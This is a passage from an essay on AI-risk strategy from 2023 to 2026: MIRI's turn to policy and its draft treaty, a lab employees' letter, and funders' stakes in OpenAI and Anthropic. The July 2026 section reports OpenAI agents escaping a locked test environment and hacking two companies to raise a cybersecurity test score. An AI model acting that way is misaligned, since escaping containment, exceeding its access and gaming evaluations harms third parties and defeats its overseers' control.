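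The overhang objection is strong against a six-month pause that covers only training runs. Chipmakers would keep making chips and researchers would keep improving their algorithms, so the labs could train a much larger system as soon as the pause ended. Yudkowsky's version would avoid part of this problem by also restricting chips. Still, if the agreement collapsed after ten years, developers might have ten years of unused ideas to apply at once.

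Critics also feared that a pause would favour careless developers, as Alexander had argued in 2022. That is true of a voluntary pause, which would hold back only those who agreed to it. An enforced worldwide ban would hold back everyone, but it would need the threats that had alarmed Yudkowsky's readers. People who reject a voluntary pause for this reason have to accept the drawbacks of an enforced ban or give up on stopping AI.

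### The strategy update of January 2024

MIRI changed its priorities during 2023 and explained them in January 2024. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, ranked policy first, communication second and research third. The policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it out of the wrong hands.

Until recently, Bourgon wrote, MIRI had hoped more for a technical solution than for an agreement of this kind. One reason it changed its mind was that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which suggested that less time was left for alignment research. In a poll that autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI and a mean of 14.6, raised by one answer of 52 years. The other reason was that outsiders were listening. Yudkowsky's article was TIME's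 most visited page for a week. When Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

Others in AI safety also revised their hopes. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, recalls that people in the field gave a global pause little chance until about 2023, then rightly decided that its chances were better than they had thought. MIRI's Bourgon wrote that policy work was very unlikely to save humanity but that every other plan he knew of looked worse. If governments would not impose a moratorium yet, he wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous projects later. This partly answers Shulman's objection, because governments can prepare for a halt before they are ready to impose one.

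One MIRI staff member dissented in a note to the update. The dissenter thought MIRI had a greater advantage in research in the medium to long term, and expected persuading lab leaders and scientists to achieve more than regulation in the next one to three years. The forecast about regulation was right, since no government halted frontier training in that period, but the lab leaders did not stop either. A reader on the EA Forum predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research.

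Bourgon acknowledged that MIRI had originally aimed to hasten superhuman AI and that this aim rested on a mistake. He also said MIRI should drop any belief or strategy that proved wrong. But he presented the new strategy as a response to failed research and a changed public mood, and did not ask whether MIRI's earlier publicity had sped up the AI development it now wanted governments to halt.

### Plain speaking as a strategy

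In May 2024 MIRI published its communications strategy, which aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide "before it is too late". MIRI expected ordinary political bargaining to weaken strong laws into useless compromises. It therefore thought legislators would act only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

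Several people had advised the communications manager to be more diplomatic and save MIRI's credibility for requests that might succeed. She rejected the advice, writing that plenty of groups already took the pragmatic approach and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave a weaker message in public. She also believed that audiences recognise manipulation, and that a cautious message could not motivate measures as drastic as a shutdown. MIRI accepted that some people might stop inviting it to meetings.

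MIRI's plan excluded organising protests, which it left to groups better suited to them, and building demonstrations of frightening AI. MIRI wanted to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, who was already short of time and energy. It still thought that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy.

In the strategy, MIRI asked people to reconsider if they had long known about the risk but had kept silent or talked only to insiders. This is the closest the strategy comes to self-criticism. MIRI did not say whether it had done the same, though Yudkowsky had admitted in 2022 that he had spent years avoiding statements that might cause panic.

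### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The strategy included plans for a short book for general readers, which Yudkowsky and Soares published on 16 September 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The book became a bestseller and was endorsed by people as different as the actor Whoopi Goldberg and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

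Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out MIRI's case in *The Problem*. They argued that AI would not stop at human ability, citing Go, where within a year programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. They also argued that a superintelligence would probably pursue goals, and that current methods would very likely give it the wrong ones. They concluded that governments could still avert catastrophe if they responded aggressively enough.

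Will MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, disagreed about how certain AI was to kill everyone. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the opposing view is that the risk of an AI takeover is something like 1% to 40%, and that people should pursue many technical and political measures that each help a little, which could include slowing AI. If that range is right, a halt has to be weighed against less drastic measures, whereas someone who thinks death is nearly certain will see little value in any measure that lets the AI race continue.

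Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for Asterisk magazine, thought its authors had failed to update their views. Yudkowsky's 2008 posts were about hand-coded programs, and for years he doubted that neural networks would get far. He has since admitted that this was a mistake. The book is about neural networks, but Collier found that it reached the same conclusions. She pointed out that today's systems learn from human writing and so absorb human values and ways of thinking, which might count against MIRI's argument.

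A MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on the design of the AI. The employee wrote that it is very hard to give any sufficiently powerful system the right goals, and harder still when engineers grow the system by training instead of writing each part. This fits what Yudkowsky told Amodei and Steinhardt in 2013, when he already doubted that anyone could add safety to a finished system. But if the conclusion holds for every possible design, experience with real systems can do little to test it, as Collier complained.

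### The draft treaty

MIRI put a tentative treaty on the book's website when the book came out. In November 2025, its technical governance team released a fuller draft agreement, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence while people kept using existing AI.

The draft measures a training run by the total number of arithmetical operations it takes (FLOP). Its main limits are:

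| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed under monitoring |
| Owning more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide | Allowed only in registered, monitored facilities |

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the ban would start at a twentieth of what OpenAI had used by 2023. The limit on chips supports the limit on training. An H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them running at full speed would pass the monitoring threshold in about a week but would take around two years to reach the banned level. A group hiding a small cluster could therefore break the reporting rule quickly but not build a frontier system.

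Better algorithms would weaken these limits, because developers could get the same ability from fewer operations. The draft therefore also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. These restrictions would be harder to enforce than the limits on chips, because inspectors can count chips and check how they are used, but an algorithm can exist on a laptop or in someone's head. The coalition could respond to violations with measures that escalate from economic pressure to force.

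The usual objection to such a system is that it concentrates power in a coalition that tracks the world's chips, polices research and threatens outsiders. The coalition's leading members would also have the best opportunity to cheat. In 2023 Yudkowsky answered that there should be no exceptions for governments or armies, so that nobody would own the dangerous technology. That removes the biggest reward for cheating, but only if America and China can inspect each other's secret projects. The draft relies on verification because the two countries trust each other so little.

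### The fundraiser of 2025

MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years at the end of 2025. It had spent about $7.1 million that year and expected a budget of around $8 million for 2026. It needed $16 million to hold two years' expenses in reserve and had $10 million, so it set out to raise $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million.

The money was for persuading the public and turning the treaty into proposals politicians could use. Bourgon had just testified to a Canadian House of Commons committee, and Aaron Scher of the governance team had been invited to speak to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about verification. MIRI reported that members of Congress had told it the book had influenced their thinking, but admitted that this had not yet led to much action.

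In the appeal, MIRI told donors that from 2000 to about 2022 it had worked mainly on technical research to make superhuman AI possible without a catastrophe. This account left out MIRI's original aim, which Bourgon had acknowledged two years earlier.

A potential donor on the EA Forum asked which of MIRI's past projects had succeeded and what each had cost. An employee, speaking personally, named the early theoretical research and the book as successes, and defended a later research push as "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing. The employee was open about the failure but judged the push by whether it had been sensible to try. Nobody in the exchange raised the possibility that MIRI had hastened AI.

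### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the internet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents had hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said the world might have to "pace the rate of AI development".

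A week later, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed. The signatories warned that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition stopped any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

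In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures on the letter. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request. One early count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's.

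The word "pace" helped to attract supporters. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine, at least until someone can turn it off. The request was still close to the off switch that MIRI had proposed two years earlier, and people building the technology now supported it.

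Soares welcomed the statement but called it "decent by the standards of 2024" and went through it clause by clause. Its opening says that AI could create a much better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts were arguing over whether the chance of destroying civilisation was 2–20% or above 90%, and that engineers who disagreed this way about a bridge would close it at once. He doubted that security measures or oversight could restrain an AI that was improving itself. In his version, society "may need the option to stop" before automated research got out of control.

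Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's sentence was better but thought that many signatories would have refused to sign a statement that said "stop". MIRI had faced the same choice between blunt wording and broader support in 2024. The cautious wording got the heads of rival labs to support preparing for a slowdown, which blunt statements had not done, but it also allowed people who would never agree to a halt to sign.

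### Calls for a ban, and doubts about stopping alone

Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that, by September, bills to ban superintelligent AI were before lawmakers in America and Britain. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act at once instead of waiting for another warning. MIRI's leaders also thought the warnings had begun. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) wrote that agents had started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, before hacking other companies in July, and that the July incident was much worse than OpenAI had first suggested.

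Alexander supported work towards a global pause but thought that enthusiasm for stopping had gone too far. He objected to the idea that a careful company must stop even if its rivals do not. He argued that if the race continues, a careful company in the lead will have a few months to study alignment with very advanced systems before the next company catches up, and that it will lose those months if it stops too early.

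Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, proposed that a lab stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. He thought this might be easier to arrange than a promise to pause whenever others did, because a company can define its own pause and need not judge ambiguous evidence about its rivals. A lab would lose much less under his version if the pause failed, but its managers would still have to give up part of their lead without knowing whether anyone would copy them.

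Others feared that governments would regulate too much or that humanity would never resume AI development after a halt. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considered both fears badly out of proportion. She argued that clumsy rules would mostly slow AI down, which she wanted anyway, and that people were unlikely to forget a technology with such large benefits. She compared the second fear to someone on fire who refuses water in case they can never get warm again. Her argument is persuasive for a delay of a few decades, though less so for people who hope AI will save their own lives.

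### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

Amodei had called for slower development in September. On 30 November he gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing laws with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helped to build its successor. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believed that authoritarian states must not build it first and that people could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build it safely.

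Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had also delayed its own training. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that the delay was six weeks and that the company had moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Weeks earlier, ABC News (2026), in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, had reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. The delay was a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, but it was small compared with that acceleration.

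Amodei's essay got a mixed reception from people who wanted more than it proposed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported much of the proposed legislation, including Amodei's wish to let states pass stricter laws, but rejected the underlying belief that careful management and moderate caution can make the risk very small. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will push its rivals to match them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz answered that Anthropic was also drawing those rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that even its best practices were "woefully inadequate".

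Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction. Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so an American slowdown alone would not be enough and the two countries would probably need an agreement. The group wants AI research paused as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America is serious, followed by a determined effort to negotiate. If China refused and kept racing, the group would have America resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Yudkowsky had ruled out that fallback in 2023, when he wrote that the allies should keep the moratorium and destroy the data centres of any country that broke it.

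## AI-risk funders' second thoughts about their money in the labs

The people who paid for much of the early work on AI risk also put money into the companies they worried about. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2021 Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, led the first large investment in Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose wealth funds Open Philanthropy, also invested in Anthropic.

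The usual defence of funding AI companies is that they would find the money elsewhere, and that they may listen to a backer who cares about safety when they would not listen to an outsider. But the backer's money still pays for capabilities work, and the backer's support reassures recruits and critics. An investor also gets richer if the lab succeeds, and so may find it harder to oppose the lab later.

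### Why Open Philanthropy backed OpenAI

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. The foundation proposed something larger, general support of $10 million a year for three years, with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joining OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained its reasons in a March note that OpenAI's staff reviewed before publication. It expected more of the benefit to come from the partnership than from the money. Karnofsky would visit OpenAI about once a week, and he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work.

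The foundation wanted to be close to a company that employed leading researchers, advanced the state of the art and openly aimed at AI powerful enough to transform society. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It reasoned that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than any group that only worked on reducing the risk. The foundation had disagreed with OpenAI's launch message about spreading AI widely, but no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them.

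Open Philanthropy was right about how important OpenAI would become. But a donor who expects a company to become that powerful has reason to worry about helping it. The foundation did not discuss in its note whether its money might hasten dangerous AI or intensify the race with DeepMind. Ben Hoffman raised both concerns within weeks.

The note ended by disclosing that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it had relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which companies fitted its description. So at least two of the people advising it on such matters worked for the company that got the money. The foundation did consult other labs and safety groups, and it hid nothing, but the advice it received was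 less independent than it should have been for a grant of this size.

### How much the $30 million mattered

Open Philanthropy's $30 million was 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers announced at its launch. But Richard Ngo points out that the backers did not deliver most of that money. According to TechCrunch figures he cites, OpenAI received only $133 million in donations. Open Philanthropy therefore supplied roughly a fifth of all the charity OpenAI ever received, about 23% if the $133 million includes the foundation's money and about 18% if it doesn't.

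In 2017 Open Philanthropy wrote that it often hesitated to provide too much of a grantee's budget, but that it was comfortable with its grant to OpenAI because OpenAI had other significant sources of money. Ngo treats the grant as an example of "jumping down the slippery slope", his phrase for helping to bring about an outcome because it seems inevitable.

Supplying a fifth of the donations doesn't mean that Open Philanthropy's grant produced a fifth of OpenAI's progress. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, more than thirty times the grant, so the grant's effect depends largely on whether OpenAI would have got that far without it. Someone on the EA Forum who had reread the 2016 correspondence and discussed it with Karnofsky thought there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start up without the grant. This person thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of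 money sooner and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit company. If so, the grant slightly delayed OpenAI's turn to investors. The other possibility this person raised was that the other early donors might have given more.

Another participant answered that OpenAI needed impressive results before anyone would invest $1 billion, and that such results are partly luck. The participant compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, each with perhaps a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. With those invented odds, a lab that can afford 103 draws has a 64.5% chance of at least one success, and 30 more draws raise it to 73.7%. The participant conceded that the gain would be small if OpenAI had access to much more money.

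The first person, who had sat on the board of another AI lab, Vicarious, rejected the comparison. Vicarious had kept raising money without a spectacular breakthrough because investors liked its story and its smaller results. OpenAI could also, in theory, have asked its founders for the rest of the promised $1 billion, though this point is weak if they gave as little as TechCrunch reported. The grant may have had a modest effect on OpenAI's progress, but little in the exchange suggests that OpenAI would have collapsed without the grant.

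In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (April 2017), Hoffman had started from the opposite assumption, that Open Philanthropy's $30 million meant little to OpenAI. He argued that OpenAI must therefore have been giving up a board seat for something other than money. He thought it was getting public support as a company devoted to safety as well as capabilities. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants put together.

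The recollections on the EA Forum partly support him. In them, Sam Altman was not pleading for money. He would have been happy to have Open Philanthropy on board but would not have minded a refusal. If OpenAI had little need for the money, the grant can't have sped up its research much. But that also makes Hoffman's complaint more plausible, because the foundation's good name was harder to get elsewhere than its money.

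### The smaller grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy first funded MIRI in 2016, with a grant of $500,000. Ngo thinks this was largely compensation for the time MIRI had spent answering the foundation's questions. In 2017 the foundation gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. That October it gave MIRI $3.75 million, also over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. University groups received almost $10 million that year, so MIRI got less than a tenth of the foundation's 2017 spending on AI safety.

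Ngo blames a respect for prestige. Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and later recalled that the most important fact about MIRI, for him, was its lack of "impressive endorsements" from apparent experts. He changed his mind after prominent people welcomed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Ngo complains that Karnofsky then gave most of the money to prestigious institutions, even though the people without prestige had been right about the danger. In 2017 the foundation decided against giving MIRI more partly because few AI researchers supported its theoretical work, which the foundation therefore expected to attract few newcomers. Ngo objects that most AI researchers did not yet take the risk seriously.

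It is harder to show that MIRI would have used the money better. MIRI judged in 2020 that its main research programme had largely failed. Wei Dai told Ngo that a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for MIRI's own attempt to build a powerful AI, though others dispute that MIRI still had such a plan. Ngo is more persuasive about the field as a whole. One foundation provided so much of the money that its preferences helped shape what people meant by alignment research, and it preferred work that mainstream AI researchers and the labs found respectable.

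### What Karnofsky did with his seat

Karnofsky had more formal power than any other funder. In early 2018 OpenAI listed four board members: Karnofsky and three of its founders, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever.

Open Philanthropy had said in 2017 that it would ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. The defender on the EA Forum named no such changes, was unsure what they could legally share, and added that it is hard to prove what any one director changed. Speaking generally, the defender said Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. He may also have prevented mistakes that outsiders never heard about. But while he was a director, OpenAI created a for-profit company, took Microsoft's money and released GPT-3, so his presence did not stop it from competing commercially.

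In a 2023 interview, Karnofsky said the seat on OpenAI's board had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. He knew some people thought OpenAI had harmed the world by advancing and publicising AI. He agreed that faster progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare, but he did not disown the grant.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had since hired him. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is now his wife. These ties make Karnofsky a less independent judge of whether safety-minded people should support AI companies, but they are not evidence of a hidden motive, since Open Philanthropy disclosed the relationship from the start.

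### Jaan Tallinn and the failure of "Plan A"

Tallinn became interested in AI risk through Yudkowsky's essays. The two met for four hours at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), and Tallinn later invested early in DeepMind and joined its board. He told Semafor that he had wanted "to displace money that doesn't care", in the hope of steering AI companies towards safety.

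Jaan Tallinn offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI but never invested in the company. When he heard that Dario Amodei was leaving OpenAI, he contacted him immediately, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. He liked the idea of a company focused on safety, but also thought "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed everyone up. He discussed the investment with Nate Soares and Yudkowsky at around that time. He did not take a board seat, and argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, to represent his concerns.

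By April 2023 Tallinn had told Semafor that the strategy, which he called "Plan A," had failed. Anthropic and the other labs he had funded had not signed the pause letter from the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded. Anthropic explained that it never signed petitions. Tallinn complained that people who were worried in private avoided doing anything about it in public. He still considered Anthropic by far the most careful lab, and noted that it had held back its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety problems. But he was not sure that Anthropic or anyone else should be building such dangerous systems, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used in training.

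Tallinn did not conclude that he should have kept his money out of Anthropic. In a later online exchange with critics, he described his policy as roughly to "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He was certain Anthropic could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. He thought its founders had wanted to limit how much venture capitalists' profit motive shaped their early strategy, and that sympathetic investors might have helped them recruit, though he was unsure about the recruiting.

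He also saw the shares as a kind of insurance. They become very valuable if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work most needs money. They may disappoint if it advances slowly, but then his donations are less urgently needed. He acknowledged that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the money may arrive too late if dangerous AI comes soon.

Tallinn accepted one criticism as fair. An investor can truthfully say that a company would have found the money without him, but if every worried investor reasons this way, the company gets money from all of them. Tallinn therefore thought people should judge the policy they would want everyone in their position to follow, not just the effect of one cheque. Dai, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, doubted that this reasoning applied well to people, who differ so much that one person's decision is weak evidence of another's.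 His own objections were simpler. Tallinn's concession does not depend on any special theory, since several funders from the same small community did make the same choice.

Tallinn's influence has shrunk as Anthropic has grown. In April 2026 he told Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast Manifold, that each stakeholder had less and less of a voice, and that it was hard to follow events from outside the San Francisco area. Anthropic had recently delayed the release of a powerful model called Mythos. Tallinn saw the delay as the first serious sign of self-restraint by a leading lab, but when Hsu asked whether he had helped bring it about, he said he had played no direct part. He added that he did not think he could make a company do something it did not want to do.

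He also said he had turned down the board seat because it would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute. He therefore gave up formal power partly to protect his freedom to campaign, which has since become his main way of influencing AI. He told Hsu that lobbying American officials had achieved little under the current administration, and that he was now trying to build popular demand for rules. He supports international agreement on slowing AI, and thinks the main obstacle is that most governments do not yet understand how much trouble they are in.

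Tallinn went further in a BBC interview in early December 2026. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, quotes him as saying "that process needs to stop" about the training of new models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*, reports him as saying that no government had yet realised what would happen in the next few years unless it acted. Faisal puts Tallinn's stake in Anthropic at about $18 billion, some 145 times the size of the entire round he led in 2021. According to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), the company made him a billionaire.

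### Dustin Moskovitz and the Anthropic share sale

Moskovitz has backed two labs and become uneasy about both. After paying for the 2017 grant, he fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the organization became more of a business. He also invested in Anthropic's 2021 round, on Karnofsky's advice according to one critic. He served as an observer on Anthropic's board, a role that allows attending meetings but not voting.

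Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, the first public step towards selling its shares on the stock market. The sale on 19 November raised more than $80 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. A New York Times article that morning, quoted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026), reported that Moskovitz's stake would probably be worth billions but that the occasion seemed to fill him with worry. He had written several times on social media that Anthropic, and AI in general, was moving too fast for society to control.

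In a statement to the newspaper, Moskovitz somewhat distanced himself from the company and said that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested "to promote safety". This explains his motive in 2021 but does not show that the investment worked. He worries about how fast Anthropic is moving. An influential backer might have hoped to change that, but an observer without a vote had no formal means of doing so. The share sale weakens his position further, because a company that can raise $80 billion from the public does not need to keep its first supporters happy.

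### What the money could and could not buy

The largest early investment in Anthropic bought the least influence. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave heavily to effective altruist causes, put $500 million of the exchange's money into non-voting Anthropic shares after the first round. FTX then collapsed, and Fortune reports that its stake was sold in 2024 for $884 million, which went towards repaying its customers. Karnofsky had a vote at OpenAI, but founders outnumbered him. Neither Tallinn nor Moskovitz had a vote on Anthropic's board.

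Tallinn argues that his money did little harm because Anthropic could easily have replaced it, and Open Philanthropy's defender said much the same about OpenAI. But founders who can easily replace a funder have little reason to obey it, so the funder is less responsible for what the company does but has to rely on the founders' goodwill. Better terms would not have solved this problem. A funder can make demands if its money is essential, but then it is plainly helping to build the company.

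Investing in a company to displace careless investors works only if the company wants a limited amount of money. That may have been true of Anthropic's first round, and Tallinn is probably right that its founders had more freedom without venture capitalists. But Google had invested $300 million by early 2023, and the public has now put in hundreds of times as much. The friendly investors helped the company through its first years but did not keep other investors out.

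Critics also feared that owning part of a lab would keep people quiet. One told Tallinn that an investment looks like an endorsement and makes it socially harder to criticise the company, and suggested that he publish his concerns before investing. Tallinn agreed that signalling approval had been a reason to hesitate. He has since publicly called for an end to the activity on which his $18 billion depends, so owning the shares has not silenced him. But he was already rich, and had turned down a board seat to stay free to speak.

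By one estimate, people aligned with effective altruism might hold Anthropic shares worth $5–30 billion or more. An EA Forum commenter then warned that organisations expecting donations from those shares might go easy on Anthropic, be especially hard on OpenAI or shade their policy proposals in Anthropic's favour. The commenter gave a reason to expect bias but did not document a case of it. Such bias would be difficult to detect because it would mostly lead organisations to leave criticism unwritten.

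The best argument for the investments may be that some of the wealth from building AI can pay for the campaign to stop it, rather than that they bring influence. Tallinn gives away part of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grants grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. The fund also offered to match donations to MIRI in 2025. These sums are small compared with the industry's. Tallinn told Hsu that the world spent about $1 trillion a year on building AI and probably less than $1 billion on making it safe. He added that it is much easier to be sure of having an effect than to know whether the effect is good, because a lot of safety research has ended up helping capabilities.

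Dai had refused to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans, take part in something he thought increased AI risk, or become biased in its favour. When someone later asked whether he regretted missing a gain of about 350 times his money, which he could have given to good causes, he said he did not. He found it hard to identify people who would do more good than harm with the money, and gave Anthropic as an example of well-meaning people making things worse.

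## Post-mortems of the strategy, January 2025 to spring 2026

By 2025 some people close to the rationalist community had moved from arguing about single grants and techniques to judging its strategy as a whole. Three reviews written between January 2025 and April 2026 concluded that much of the strategy had failed, but they disagreed about where it went wrong. One blamed the public warnings about AGI, another blamed the safety researchers who scaled up GPT-3 and then founded Anthropic, and the third found that the labs had not kept their voluntary promises.

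### The charge that warnings recruited the builders

Landau-Taylor (2025) argued in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that the community had brought about what it feared. Anyone convinced that superintelligence is possible and supremely powerful has a reason to build it as well as to fear it. Software entrepreneurs heard the community's message and started companies.

Landau-Taylor was active on LessWrong from 2012 to about 2016. Much of his evidence is the familiar history of Thiel, the Puerto Rico conference and Open Philanthropy's grant. He added that Ilya Sutskever, like Musk, signed the conference's open letter months before they co-founded OpenAI. He also wrote that effective altruist leaders invited the heads of AI labs to speak and recruit at the movement's conferences from 2015, and fully backed this until leading figures began to criticise the labs publicly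 in 2022.

Landau-Taylor's most important evidence comes from 2013, when he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, why they expected an awareness campaign to help when it might inspire people to speed AI up. He writes that both already knew the argument and agreed that making things worse was entirely plausible, but neither offered a reason to think the benefits would be larger or seemed especially interested in the question. This account relies on his memory of private conversations twelve years earlier. If it is accurate, MIRI's leadership had considered the danger before OpenAI existed and carried on without an answer to it. He admits that his own forecast was partly wrong, since he had imagined a deliberate sprint against foreign projects, not American companies competing for profit.

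He is less convincing on how much difference the warnings made. He shows that the founders and funders knew one another and had heard the same arguments, but he does not estimate how much later AI would have arrived without the warnings.

He expected the same mistake in Washington. If campaigners persuaded the American government that AI would decide humanity's future, he argued, it would develop AI for the military, probably with the same researchers. The military did give Anthropic a $200 million contract in 2025. But the administration that signed it was openly hostile to "AI safety", so the contract is poor evidence that safety campaigners had persuaded it.

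A LessWrong commenter on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* wished the community had never believed this prediction. In the early years, fear of a military programme was one reason people avoided the government and took their message to Silicon Valley instead. The commenter thought soldiers might have been a better audience, because they are used to thinking about adversaries and are not in the habit of moving fast and breaking things. Nobody can test this now, but the choice of audience may have done as much harm as the message.

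The essay is weakest on timing. Landau-Taylor saw no reason to think superintelligence was coming soon, and progress since January 2025 has made that position very hard to hold. He also argued that delay might do harm, because American institutions were becoming less competent and AI might arrive when they were at their worst. He recommended repairing institutions instead. Several readers replied that he had misunderstood the purpose of delay, which was to allow more technical work on alignment, and that this work accumulates from year to year even while governments decline. An organiser from the campaign group PauseAI argued that a treaty would require an informed public and a government able to act, and that these would leave society better prepared for AI in any case.

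### Whether there was one movement with one plan

Another LessWrong reader objected that there was no single "doomer" movement of the kind Landau-Taylor described. As more people noticed how fast AI was advancing, they naturally reacted in different and partly incompatible ways. The reader doubted that one coherent safety plan was possible, or even desirable when so much was uncertain. Someone else pointed out that most AI policy organisations were not trying to slow AI. They worked to make the labs more transparent, direct money to safety research, prepare international agreements or hold back China.

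Landau-Taylor had partly anticipated this. He described a coalition whose members disagreed about export controls, treaties and safety standards, and agreed only that something must be done. He thought its lack of discipline was one reason the labs could so easily use its money and talent. The objection does little to weaken his claim about cause, since a loose network can start a race as easily as a disciplined party can. It does more to weaken his claim about blame, because the researchers who kept their results secret at MIRI and those who trained GPT-3 at OpenAI made different decisions, even though they belonged to overlapping circles.

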